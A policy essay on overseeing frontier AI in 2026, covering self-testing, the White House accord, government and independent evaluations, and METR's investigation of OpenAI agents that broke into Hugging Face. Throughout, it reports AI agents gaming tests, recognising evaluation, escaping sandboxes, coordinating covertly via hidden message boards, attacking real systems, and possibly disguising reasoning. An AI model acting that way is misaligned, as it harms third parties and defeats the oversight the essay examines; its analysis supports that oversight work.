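This dependence has practical causes. The model runs on the developer's computers, and its results can change with the wording of a question, the tools it has or a recent update. An official who wanted to repeat the tests would need the right version, a great deal of computing power and people who know how to use both. President Trump made a cruder form of the argument after the September 2026 accord. "It's very hard to have somebody to come out and get into these models," he told reporters, as Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*.

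Examining a model is hard for outsiders, but British and American government testers have done it and found real flaws. The same difficulty will also make it hard for outsiders to notice when a company has examined its own model badly.

A company can report its test results honestly and still misjudge how dangerous a model is. Its staff choose which dangers to test for, and may miss one. They may also fail to draw out the model's full capabilities, in which case a low score reflects poor testing but looks like evidence of safety. Some models recognise that they are being tested and behave better as a result. Staff also do this work under the pressure of a launch date.

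OpenAI is a recent example. On the day of the accord, The New York Times reported that the company's executives had brushed aside internal safety warnings months before its models began breaking into outside systems. According to Duball's summary, company emails showed executives calling for faster testing, which then went ahead without appropriate security checks. A system card would not normally include such emails, so a regulator who read only the finished documents would probably never learn about the argument that came before them.

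### What happened when Boeing certified its own aircraft

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has long lacked the staff to check every part of every new aircraft, so the law lets it authorise manufacturers' employees to do some of the checking. These employees stay on the company's payroll but act on the FAA's behalf. At Boeing, the unit that did this work had about 1,500 people, while the FAA office that supervised it had about 45.

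The US Department of Transportation's inspector general found that the FAA initially delegated 28 of the 737 MAX's 87 certification plans to Boeing. These plans set out how a manufacturer will show that each part of the design meets the rules. By late 2016, the FAA had delegated 79 of 91 plans.

The aircraft included MCAS, software that could push the nose down without a command from the pilot. Boeing designed it for unusual high-speed manoeuvres, then extended it to low speeds and let it move the tail surface about four times as far. Boeing asked the FAA to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual, and the FAA officials responsible for pilot training agreed without knowing about the more powerful version. MCAS relied on one sensor at a time, and faulty readings set it off on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019. Both planes crashed, killing 346 people.

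A US House committee found in 2020 that a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated unexpectedly in a simulator, and had considered the result catastrophic. Several Boeing employees authorised to act for the FAA knew about the test, but the FAA did not. The agency had delegated so much that it no longer understood the system well enough to ask the right questions.

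Congress kept delegation but tightened it in the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act of December 2020. The FAA must now approve the individual employees who act for it and assign its own safety advisers to them. It must also review new and critical design features before delegating work on them. Manufacturers must disclose important safety information about any software that moves the controls without the pilot's command, and managers who interfere with authorised employees face civil penalties. But in 2024 an expert panel set up under the Act found that some Boeing employees still feared retaliation if they raised safety concerns.

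AI developers work under looser arrangements than the ones that failed at Boeing. Boeing's authorised employees had a formal duty to the FAA and checked the aircraft against detailed federal standards. A frontier developer's safety team reports to the company and mostly applies the company's own framework. Models also change more often than aircraft, so it would be very easy to repeat the mistake made with MCAS, where officials approved one version and passengers flew on another. SB 53 has adopted part of the aviation remedy by protecting some employees who report catastrophic risks, but it includes no power like the FAA's to review a critical new feature before the company proceeds.

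### What the companies have agreed to do together

Developers also cooperate on safety through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in July 2023. Amazon and Meta joined the following year. The Forum supports safety research, publishes guidance on testing and gives members a channel for sharing information about threats and vulnerabilities, so a developer that discovers a new attack can warn its rivals. It does not inspect its members or punish them.

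The accord of September 2026, called both the White House Accord on Super Intelligence and the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, places more demands on the companies. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) explain in *AISN #83*, the newsletter of the Center for AI Safety, that "super intelligence" here means AI, in line with the president's preferred term. Trump published the document, which has one page of commitments and one of signatures, on Truth Social. Six companies signed, including xAI, for which Musk signed. Amazon and Microsoft, which made the 2023 White House commitments, did not sign.

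The accord calls for four layers of control, as Mascellino explains. Internal controls should monitor what a model can do and how it behaves, in training and in use, and stop it from getting into systems in unintended ways. A separate internal team should check that these controls work and that staff fix any problems. The other two layers are the outside auditor and the board committee. The committee must be independent and make sure the company acts on the reports it receives.

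This structure is sensible and similar to one that banks use. The committee could matter a lot. If OpenAI's safety staff had been able to take their warnings to independent directors, the executives would at least have had to explain themselves. But bank supervisors set many of the rules that a bank's auditors apply, and can inspect the bank themselves. Under the accord, by contrast, the companies will meet regularly to work out standards on their own. Wheeler (2026), in *Trump's 'morally binding' AI pact is not enough*, objects that the accord leaves them free to define the scope and scale of their oversight. Two companies could therefore pass their audits after testing for quite different things.

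The government has not publicly assigned anyone to monitor the accord, and Duball reports that officials announced no means of enforcing it. In early October Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" under Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, with Vice President Vance and Treasury Secretary Bessent among its members (Carter, 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*). In November, when the Associated Press asked about the government's testing centre, the White House pointed to this force and to a report on AI risks that Trump had commissioned from his science advisers, according to ABC News.

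Trump named some agencies that could deal with people who use AI for harm, including the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA, but Duball notes that he left out the Federal Trade Commission. The omission matters because the commission can act against companies that deceive consumers, which might include a company that publicly promises safety controls and then fails to install them.

The signatories and the White House disagree about how much the accord settles. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Dario Amodei of Anthropic both called it "a start". David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, treated it as complete, according to Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*. Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, finds it a positive step in many ways but thinks it leaves other questions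 about governing frontier AI unanswered.

### Why self-policing worked better for nuclear power

The US nuclear industry has the most encouraging record of companies policing one another. After the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in March 1979, the companies that ran American reactors founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), and all of them joined. Roughly every two years, INPO sends each plant a team that includes experienced staff from other companies. The team spends about two weeks watching people work, and INPO then grades the plant. It has traditionally announced the grades at a private meeting of the industry's chief executives, so a chief executive whose plant got a low grade has had to sit among peers who know about it.

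The political scientist Joseph Rees explained INPO's success in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994). Every company believed that another serious accident anywhere could close the whole industry. The companies also had little reason to hide good practice from one another, because most were regional monopolies that did not compete for customers. The industry's insurer made INPO membership a condition of cover, and later took INPO's grades into account when setting premiums.

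INPO also had the backing of a public regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. INPO had criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years, but the company did not fix the problems. In 1987 the commission found operators asleep in the control room and shut the plant down. INPO then took its complaints to the company's board, and the top executives left. Peer pressure worked on this company only after the commission had closed the plant. The commission's role also makes it hard to say how much INPO contributed to the industry's improved safety record.

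AI developers meet only some of these conditions. They are few and share a reputation to some extent, as the public reaction to the incidents of 2026 shows. But they compete fiercely for customers, staff and investors, and one company can gain business from another's scandal. They have no joint inspectors who visit and grade them, and the United States has no AI regulator that can shut a developer down as the nuclear commission shut Peach Bottom. Jensen Huang of Nvidia told reporters after the accord that the developers were "moving together as one", but the way they compete suggests otherwise.

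Self-policing still has advantages. A developer can write a new test on the day its researchers discover a new danger, whereas New York's law takes effect more than a year after the governor signed it. Developers also know things about their models that no outsider could work out quickly, including how the models were trained and which problems came up along the way. Any workable system will need this knowledge, and rules that punished companies for searching thoroughly for problems would make everyone less safe.

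Competition is the main reason to doubt that self-policing is enough. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, concedes that commercial incentives can cause "a race to the bottom", and argues that companies should slow the growth of AI's capabilities so that safety work can keep up. A company that slows down alone may lose customers to one that does not. OpenAI allowed for this in the 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, under which it may relax its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI said it would first confirm that the risks had changed, and would announce the decision publicly. But if every developer adopted a similar clause, the least careful one could set the standard for the rest.

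## Government testing before release

Government testers can act as a check on developers, but in Britain and the United States they can test an unreleased model only if its developer provides it. Since June 2026, the White House has also been involved in decisions about who may use the most capable American models and when, which has made it harder to distinguish safety testing from government approval.

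### From the agreement to the report

Government testing depends on agreements with developers, because no American or British law requires them to submit a model. CAISI has had agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic since 2024 and added three more developers in May 2026. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the 2024 agreements left out some frontier companies and did not provide for telling the public about the tests.

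The developer then supplies a version of the model, often with safeguards reduced or removed. The choice of version can greatly affect the results. UK AISI tested Claude Mythos Preview before its limited release in April 2026 and found that it could not finish Cooling Tower, a simulated attack on industrial control systems. By May, AISI had received a newer checkpoint (a saved version of the model), which it reported had completed the simulation. A developer acting in good faith can therefore receive a report on a weaker model than the one it later uses.

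The testers run the model on isolated computers, but isolation is difficult to achieve. In one experiment in 2026, UK AISI put an AI agent in a sandbox, a sealed-off computing environment, and the agent worked out the institute's name and inferred who was operating it. Then, during a routine cyber test, agents took what AISI describes as "sustained, unsanctioned action directed at real people and organisations". Anthropic's Mythos 5 had pursued a supply-chain attack, which means tampering with software that other people install. The companies that the institute was checking had had the same kind of accident. The institute disclosed the incident, and on 1 October it described the security changes it had made and the work that remained. The Congressional Research Service also warns that attackers may target federal systems because they hold sensitive details about models.

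The tests range from short puzzles to simulated attacks that take hours. Staff also have to check how a model got its answer, because scores alone can mislead. In July 2026, UK AISI reported that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations.

Testers then tell the developer what flaws they found so it can fix them. UK AISI has also tried to defeat the monitoring systems that frontier companies use internally. Companies probably volunteer for testing partly because they get expert criticism for free.

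Finally, the testers either publish their results or keep them private. Publication is most valuable when a government result conflicts with a company's. On 1 September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) described GPT-6 Astra as the company's most aligned model. OpenAI had given its models a difficult task and the opportunity to break into the surrounding computer systems instead. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model, tried to break in in 56 percent of tests, while Astra never did. Four weeks later, UK AISI reported that in its own simulations GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised supply-chain attacks more often than earlier OpenAI models. Both results can be true because the tests were different, but anyone who had read only the company's account would have been too reassured.

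### How Britain tests a model's hacking ability

UK AISI has made its cyber tests much harder in 2026 because models kept passing them. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* begins with "capture the flag" challenges, in which a model must find and exploit a weakness in a computer system to retrieve hidden text. Mythos Preview succeeded 73 percent of the time on expert-level challenges, which no model could complete before April 2025.

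A real attack takes dozens of such steps in a row, so the institute also builds cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for a model to attack. One range, The Last Ones, has 32 steps, from looking around a company's network to taking it over completely. The institute estimates that a person would need about 20 hours to finish it. Mythos Preview finished it in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average. Each attempt was limited to 100 million tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. The model was still improving when it reached that limit, so an attacker who could pay for more tokens might have got further.

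After April the institute built harder ranges in consultation with Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC). The hardest is Zero Energy. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both OpenAI models succeeded in every run they completed. *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra Cracks the UK's Toughest Cyber Test in Five Hours* (Faisal, 2026) gives the number of runs.

| | The Last Ones | Zero Energy |
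|---|---|---|
| Results published | April 2026 | December 2026 |
| Simulated target | A small company network with weak defences | A hardened network at a fictional company doing sensitive commercial research |
| Did the designers plant a way in? | Yes | No |
| Best results | Claude Mythos Preview: 3 of 10 attempts | GPT-6 Astra: 11 of 11 completed runs; GPT-6.2 Astra: 12 of 12 |
| Model that failed | Claude Opus 4.6, which averaged 16 of 32 steps | GPT-5.6 Sol, in every attempt |

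These samples are small. Mythos Preview succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts, so its true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 7 to 65 percent. Twelve successes in 12 attempts is stronger evidence, but a model that solves the range 78 percent of the time would still have about a 5 percent chance of a perfect score (0.78¹² ≈ 0.05). The gap between GPT-5.6 Sol and the two Astra models is too large to be due to chance.

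The result also has limits that more runs would not remove. UK AISI switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so an ordinary customer could not expect the same help. Nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models more initial access than the institute had intended. The test shows that the models can get through a well-secured network on their own once they have a foothold, but it does not show how they would perform against an alert security team.

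Even so, Geo News' *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reported that the speed of progress had caught the institute off guard. Experts had spent five months building Zero Energy, according to Faisal. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50, and the median run cost $168. Such rapid progress is a serious problem for government testing in general, because once every leading model passes a test, it can no longer show which of them is more dangerous, and a public body has to spend more months building another.

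Publication had a practical use. *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the NCSC told organisations to reassess their resilience now. But the results were published late for anyone who wanted to question the release of GPT-6 Astra. By 1 September, OpenAI had concluded from its own tests that the model met its "Critical" threshold for cyber abilities, and had delayed parts of the release while it strengthened safeguards. UK AISI's results supported that rating three months later, though the institute may have shared them with OpenAI privately before then.

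### What Executive Order 14409 provides

President Trump signed the order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026) on 2 June 2026. Its third section gave officials 60 days to set up a new system of government testing. The Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) lead the work. They must consult NIST, which houses CAISI, among other bodies, but the order does not mention CAISI.

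Officials must first develop a classified process for measuring AI models' cyber abilities. They must also set the threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The NSA director decides this after consulting other officials, who share assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate". A developer could therefore learn that its model is covered without learning exactly why.

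Officials must also work with developers to design a voluntary framework that lets a developer ask the government whether a model still in development is covered. If it is, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before the model's planned release to "other trusted partners", whom the government helps to choose. The government must protect the developer's secrets while it has the model.

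The order counts these 30 days back from the release to trusted partners, although news reports often describe them as the period before wider release. Suppose a developer plans to give a model to selected banks and hospitals on 1 March. The government could have it from 30 January, and the public might not get it until April or May. Testers would then have more than 30 days before public release, if they keep their access while the partners are using the model.

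The section covers only cyber abilities. A model that could help someone make a pathogen but was mediocre at hacking would not qualify. CAISI's own agreements cover biological and chemical risks, so those tests depend on the smaller and poorer of the two systems. The order also provides no new money. The Congressional Research Service warns of gaps if major developers decline to take part, the criteria are too narrow or the review is too short.

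Section 3 of the order ends by stating that nothing in it should be read to "authorize the creation of a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". This clause limits only the powers created by that section. Elsewhere, the order preserves agencies' existing powers under other laws and states that it creates no right enforceable in court. Officials can therefore still restrict a model under, say, export control law, and a developer cannot sue to enforce the clause against licensing.

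### The unpublished framework

A White House official said that the framework was finished by its August deadline and that talks on the next steps had begun (Stanciuc, 2026, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers*). Hess reported that the White House had no plans to publish it (2026, *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review*). It was still unpublished on 10 September (CBS News, 2026, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*) and in mid-October, when Conner could not establish which models it covered or who had seen it (2026, *The Many Open Questions*).

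Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, wrote that the big companies had read the rules while officials had largely left open-source developers out of the preview. Groups on both the left and the right called for the rules to be published.

Open-source developers may have less to comply with, because the framework reportedly exempts American open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. This is a strange exemption for a security programme. UK AISI found that recent Chinese open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, matched the cyber abilities of closed models released only four to seven months earlier. If American open-weight models lag by a similar amount, an exempt model could have the abilities that put a closed model under review a few months earlier, and its developer could not recall the copies people had already downloaded.

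Keeping the benchmark secret makes sense because a published list of test tasks would show attackers what the NSA thinks is possible, and developers could train their models to do well on it. These reasons don't apply to the testing procedure. Without revealing any test questions, officials could publish who decides, how long they have, which decisions a developer may appeal and whether open-weight models are exempt.

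### Whether the voluntary scheme works as approval

The MONITOR Act, a Senate bill, would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) wrote in *The strongest AI bills yet*, a Transformer newsletter dated 4 December, that the bill would in effect formalise the Trump administration's current approach. They made this point in passing, so evidence for it has to come from elsewhere.

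Ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department used export controls to force two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable, off the market. On 26 June OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners, at the government's request. Sam Altman, its chief executive, called this "bad news". On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI "the green light" for a broad launch. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that these steps, together with the secret framework, amount to licensing without authority from Congress.

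The centre leans left and has little sympathy for Trump, but people on the right reached the same view. *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the right-leaning think tank the Foundation for American Innovation (FAI), calls the result an involuntary preapproval system and says that nobody, apparently including the administration, knows the requirements for approval. OpenAI accepted the limits on GPT-5.6 but said it did not think such a process "should become the long-term default", as RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026) reports.

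The main legal counterargument, made in the law and policy journal Just Security, is that the administration could not lawfully create a permit system without a statute, and that courts would quickly block an attempt. This is probably right about a formal system, but OpenAI agreed to a request, which leaves very little for a court to review. A company that did sue would also be challenging officials whose goodwill it needs for its next release.

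The scheme worked as an approval process for at least one major model. OpenAI had planned a general release, held it back when officials asked, and went ahead when they agreed. It is less certain that every leading developer now has to wait for permission. OpenAI's September account of preparing to release GPT-6 Astra relies on the company's own Preparedness Framework and does not mention government clearance. Officials might have given clearance privately, or they might not have asked for a delay. Transformer's description is a fair account of what the administration can get companies to do, but nobody has shown that it happens every time.

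An informal approval system has most of the drawbacks of a licensing system but lacks its protections. A licensing authority normally publishes its criteria, gives reasons for refusing and faces appeals. Axios' *AI+ Government* called the current approach a "shadow AI policy", with officials intervening company by company without clear rules. After the action against Anthropic, the Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* warned that developers could lose a flagship product under criteria the public has never seen. The secrecy also makes favouritism hard to detect. The Center for American Progress imagines a president who holds back one company's model but allows the release of one from a competitor in which the president's family has invested.

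The same centre accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate, and that a president may need a temporary power to restrict a dangerous model. It wants Congress to set out that power in law and require disclosure and judicial review. This is better than returning to a purely voluntary scheme, because if a model really can break into well-secured networks for $50, the government will intervene somehow, and it is safer for everyone if the law specifies how.

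### A small centre close to the White House

CAISI should be the natural agency to do this testing, but it has been losing staff and influence. Its director lost the job in April 2026 within days of being hired, and the replacement resigned after a few months. The head of NIST has been acting director since, ABC News reports. UK AISI has about eight times CAISI's budget.

This comparison understates what the US government as a whole can do, because the NSA has its own specialists and a far larger budget. But the NSA works in secret and has no particular expertise in biology.

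In June, officials including National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross told the centre to stop publishing its model reviews while they carried out the new executive order, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. Some officials complained that the order gave a new group work the centre was already doing. By August, members of Congress were asking why publication had stopped.

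One result appeared on the British institute's website after the pause. In July the two bodies' joint assessment of Kimi K3, a Chinese model, found that it trailed the leading American closed models on cyber abilities. The administration had little reason to hide that finding. Outsiders cannot know what the centre has found about American models since June.

The Associated Press contrasts this with car safety, where government researchers crash cars into walls, publish the data and set national standards. Car buyers can use those results to compare two cars, but the benefits agency buying a claims agent has no such results for comparing two American AI models, even though its own government may have tested both.

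The centre's new informal link to a White House office has added to critics' worries. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group, told the AP she hoped such institutions would have nonpartisan or bipartisan experts.

The opposing view, that closeness to the president could bring the centre prominence and money, has some merit. A testing body with no legal powers needs somebody powerful to ask on its behalf, and the GPT-5.6 episode shows that companies comply when the White House asks. Being an obscure office in the Commerce Department did not protect the centre either, since officials were still able to silence it. But the promised benefits have yet to arrive. In November the budget was still $10 million and the reports had not resumed. Congress could give the centre both influence and some independence by fixing its budget in law, giving the director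 a set term and requiring the centre to publish at least a summary of each test.

UK AISI has no such legal protection. It is part of a government department, so ministers could order it to stop publishing at any time. So far they have let it publish unwelcome findings, including its own security incident and its criticism of GPT-6 Astra. UK AISI was testing OpenAI's next model within a few months, so it did not lose access over the criticism in that case.

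The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft in Congress, would give the American centre a much bigger job. Hashim and colleagues explain that it would put government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before internal use as well as before release. This would address a weakness of the executive order, because models can do harm before release, as the incidents of 2026 showed. The testing would also need far more staff than $10 million can pay for. Most of the draft's measures would take effect only after 18 months, by which time developers would have released several new generations of models.

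### Who gets to test first

In September 2026 the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to let US agencies review new models before the UK AI Security Institute tested them. The reason given was "Because they're American companies", according to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026). Anthropic had by then declined for the second time in a month to submit a model to the institute, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026).

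A government might reasonably want to be the first to know that a company on its territory has built something that can break into its networks. That would justify asking for early access, but it does not require the British to wait, because two teams can test copies at the same time. Making them take turns either delays the release or leaves the second team with less time. UK AISI was also the better-funded of the two centres and the only one still publishing its results, so the request held back the tester most likely to inform the public.

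On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the administration had reversed the request and that American developers could again give Britain early access to their models, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). Two days later, Conner still listed sharing models with foreign governments among the questions the secret framework left open.

Britain's position is weaker than its testing record suggests. UK AISI has no legal right to see the models it most needs to examine, which belong to companies in another country. For a few weeks, an informal request from Washington put its access in doubt. Other governments that hope to rely on British results have the same problem.

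### Should the NSA set the standard and apply it?

The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the executive order lets the NSA director both set the standard for a covered frontier model and decide which models meet it. Nobody outside the process has the expertise and access to catch a mistake, and the public would see only the outcome. A threshold set too high would allow dangerous models to be released without review, while one set too low would delay harmless models.

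The order is a little less clear than this. Officials from several agencies develop the benchmark together, and the sentence that names the NSA director refers to "such a determination", which could mean deciding where the threshold lies, whether a particular model crosses it, or both. On any reading, the NSA would probably dominate both decisions because it has the most relevant secrets and specialists. It both defends American networks and breaks into foreign ones, so it might value the abilities it is supposed to worry about.

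The Federation's remedy is to bring in federally funded research and development centres. These are research organisations that universities and non-profits run for the government under long-term contracts. The Defense Department would designate qualified centres as assessors, and the Federation suggests four:

- MITRE's National Security Engineering Center
- the Institute for Defense Analyses' Center for Communications and Computing
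- MIT Lincoln Laboratory
- Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute

Evaluators would assess models, and federal agencies with the right clearances would keep the final decision, much as agencies do when approving cloud services under FedRAMP.

One strength of the proposal is that the centres could start sooner than a new agency, because they already have secure buildings, technical staff and defence contracts. Another is that their agreements with the government restrict outside work, so they do not depend on developers for money, as a private auditor with only five possible clients would. An extra assessor would add delay, but the Federation thinks this would be manageable because so much is already in place.

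The centres would be less independent of the government. The NSA is part of the Defense Department, which would choose the assessors and pays for much of their work. The NSA also sponsors one of the four centres, the Center for Communications and Computing. A centre that told the NSA its threshold was badly wrong would be criticising an important customer, or an agency close to one. Its report would be classified, so the agencies could ignore it without the public finding out.

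If the centres only reran the NSA's benchmark, they would miss whatever it misses. They should be allowed to design their own tests of the same abilities, and they should record their results before seeing the NSA's. It would also help if a body outside the Defense Department chose the assessors and if the congressional intelligence committees were told whenever the NSA overruled the assessors. With those changes, the remedy looks worth adopting for cyber tests, where the secrets are most sensitive and few private evaluators have clearance.

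UK AISI comes closer to providing an independent check on the NSA's judgement, because no American agency pays it and it designed Zero Energy with Britain's cyber security centre. But it can check that judgement only on models that American companies are willing and allowed to share.

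## What independent evaluators do and what access they need

Independent evaluators are usually in a weaker position than UK AISI. Most are small organisations with no minister to request access for them and, in most places, no legal right to see what a company has not published. Their work therefore depends as much on the terms of access a company grants as on their skill.

### Four kinds of outside work

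| Kind of work | Question it answers | Access it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Capability test | What can the model do? | The public product, to see its ordinary behaviour; the unreleased model with reduced safeguards, to see its underlying abilities |
| Review of a risk report | Does the company's evidence support its conclusions? | The full report, the unpublished results behind it and the staff who wrote it |
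| Audit of internal practice | Does the company do what it says it does? | Internal records, computer systems and staff interviews |
| Investigation after an incident | What happened, and why? | Logs, the model involved, records of decisions and staff interviews |

Anyone with an account can run a capability test through the public interface. To find out whether the model underneath the claims agent obeys instructions hidden in documents, a researcher could write a few hundred such documents and count how often it does. But the public product has filters, so a refusal is weak evidence of what the model could do for someone who got past them. Researchers using the public interface also can't start testing until after release, when a warning is less useful.

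Access to an unreleased model solves those two problems but leaves others. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that outsiders have often received only the final version of a model, shortly before release. By then the company may have been using the model internally for months. Many risks also depend on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every use of the model. Apollo, which evaluates models for deception, would like to do this work itself, but the Hugging Face break-in supports its argument. The main model involved was a research prototype that the company never intended to release, according to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, so a test before public release would not have covered it.

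Reviewing a risk report can take fairly few resources. OpenAI discovered that automated graders had seen some models' chains of thought (the reasoning a model writes out as it works) during training, which might have taught the models to disguise their reasoning. The company wrote an analysis of the evidence that this had not happened. Redwood Research reviewed that analysis in *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*, mostly agreed with it, and offered to review similar documents from other companies. A reviewer who has only a document can find weak reasoning in it but can't tell whether the company left out a bad result.

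Reviewers can do more if they can test what a report describes. In early 2026 a METR staff member spent three weeks at Anthropic examining some of the monitoring and security systems covered in the company's published report on sabotage risk. According to METR (2026), the exercise uncovered several new vulnerabilities, none of which severely undermined the report's main claims. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI also gave METR access to their most capable internal models for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* and told it how they used and monitored AI. An evaluator with access to several competing companies can notice when one lacks a precaution the others take.

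An audit of internal practice requires the deepest access in normal times, because evaluators need records and staff accounts to check whether a company follows its written procedures. With deep access to OpenAI, Rein and Kaufman (2026) found gaps in how the company monitors its own AI agents (*Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems*). Reuters reports that OpenAI has since made changes that METR has not checked (*AI safety group METR finds flaws in OpenAI’s internal monitoring system*, 2026).

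### Four levels of assurance

The audits that Brundage and colleagues propose would rely on deep and secure access to non-public information, which could include the model's internals, training processes, records of the company's computing use and governance, and staff interviews. To protect secrets, a few members of the audit team might read the most sensitive material on the company's premises under a strict confidentiality agreement.

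Audits vary greatly in depth, so Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to indicate how much confidence an audit deserves.

| Level | What the auditor sees | What the auditor can conclude | Is it possible yet? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Limited non-public information, much of it supplied by the company | Whether claims about a particular system hold up, assuming that the company's information is accurate | Yes; this was the best existing practice in January 2026 |
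| AAL-2 | More non-public information, including how the organisation works | How well the company manages its risks as a whole, with less reliance on its word | A near-term goal for the leading developers |
| AAL-3 | The full range of relevant systems and processes, with more claims checked directly | Whether there are subtle errors that a lighter audit would miss | No |
| AAL-4 | Enough to test every important assumption | That the company has not deceived the auditor about anything significant | No |

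Suppose a developer says it monitors all of its internal AI agents. At the lowest level, an auditor might read the company's description of its monitoring and try out the system. An AAL-2 auditor would also ask for records and interview the engineers. An AAL-4 auditor would have to be sure that the company had no undeclared computers running unmonitored agents. There is no established way for an outsider to confirm that without learning many of the company's secrets.

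The levels measure how much an auditor has checked, not how safe the company is. The public would learn more if a company badly failed an AAL-2 audit than if a rival cleanly passed an AAL-1 audit. The scale also combines depth with breadth, so some recent work is hard to place. METR's reviews inside Anthropic and OpenAI went deeper than a typical AAL-1 audit but covered only part of each company. Since January, reviews have therefore gone beyond AAL-1 in places, but none has reached AAL-2 for a whole company.

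Several of the paper's contributors work for METR, Apollo and other organisations that would probably carry out such audits. This gives them an interest in recommending more auditing, although they also know from experience which information companies hold back.

Brundage and colleagues warn that the conclusions of even a deep audit can become misleading within days or weeks, because developers constantly change their models and the software around them. They want each finding to state the conditions under which it holds and to lapse when those conditions change. A company that changed its monitoring system, for example, could no longer rely on findings about the old one.

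### METR's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in

On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, METR published a proposal for investigating such incidents. According to The Decoder, companies would log them systematically, and independent researchers would investigate the most serious ones or at least review the company's investigation. The next day, OpenAI agreed terms for an outside investigation.

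OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research, a non-profit research group, to do the investigation, according to Fortune (2026). METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes the terms of the work in unusual detail. Two METR staff members and one from Redwood worked at OpenAI's offices for six days over three visits. They took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000.

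The agreement limited the team to seven questions, mostly about what the agents did and why, and to events between 26 June and 13 July. It excluded OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security breach, the company's own investigation and its plans to prevent a repeat. METR had also proposed examining how the behaviour arose in training and whether it was part of a wider pattern, but the agreement excluded both. Greenblatt (2026), the team's Redwood member, notes in a summary of the same title that agents had been using unauthorised message boards in training since May and continued to compromise OpenAI's own systems after 13 July.

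Within those limits, the access was good. OpenAI supplied more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged, and about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' work with the chains of thought intact. Nine OpenAI researchers answered questions at some length. The investigators could not search OpenAI's systems, so they had to ask for any further data. They also could not test how the model behind most of the attack would have behaved in slightly different circumstances, because OpenAI had blocked access to it, even for its own researchers.

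The agents had been working on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent must break into a program through one specified weakness and retrieve a hidden piece of text. The benchmark's creators estimate that 30 to 40 percent of the programs cannot be broken into that way. Agents stuck on impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat and found that they could leave one another messages in a shared internal software store. About 1,200 agents used this message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face, mainly to learn how the benchmark was scored.

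The agents did not need the attack even to cheat. Within hours they had worked out how to produce the hidden text for any task, but they believed a scorer would read their transcripts and disqualify them for getting it improperly. OpenAI was not using such a scorer, so the agents could have gotten perfect scores by submitting the text.

The report's timeline also raises questions about OpenAI's management. The agents' activity caused an outage on 4 July, and OpenAI opened a security investigation the next day. On 6 July it replaced the software store, which erased the messages the agents had left there. It approved restarting the experiments on 7 July, and by the following evening agents were exchanging messages again. A regulator would probably first want to know whether OpenAI should have restarted so soon, but the agreement excluded that question.

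Time was another constraint. OpenAI originally gave the investigators two days on its premises and about 285 transcripts, which it had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. To its credit, it then invited them back twice and gave them much more data. Until the third visit, they thought the word "PHASEONE" in the agents' messages referred to a stage of a project. It was part of an agent's name, usually that of an agent that had organised much of the cheating. A report written after the first two days would probably have got this wrong.

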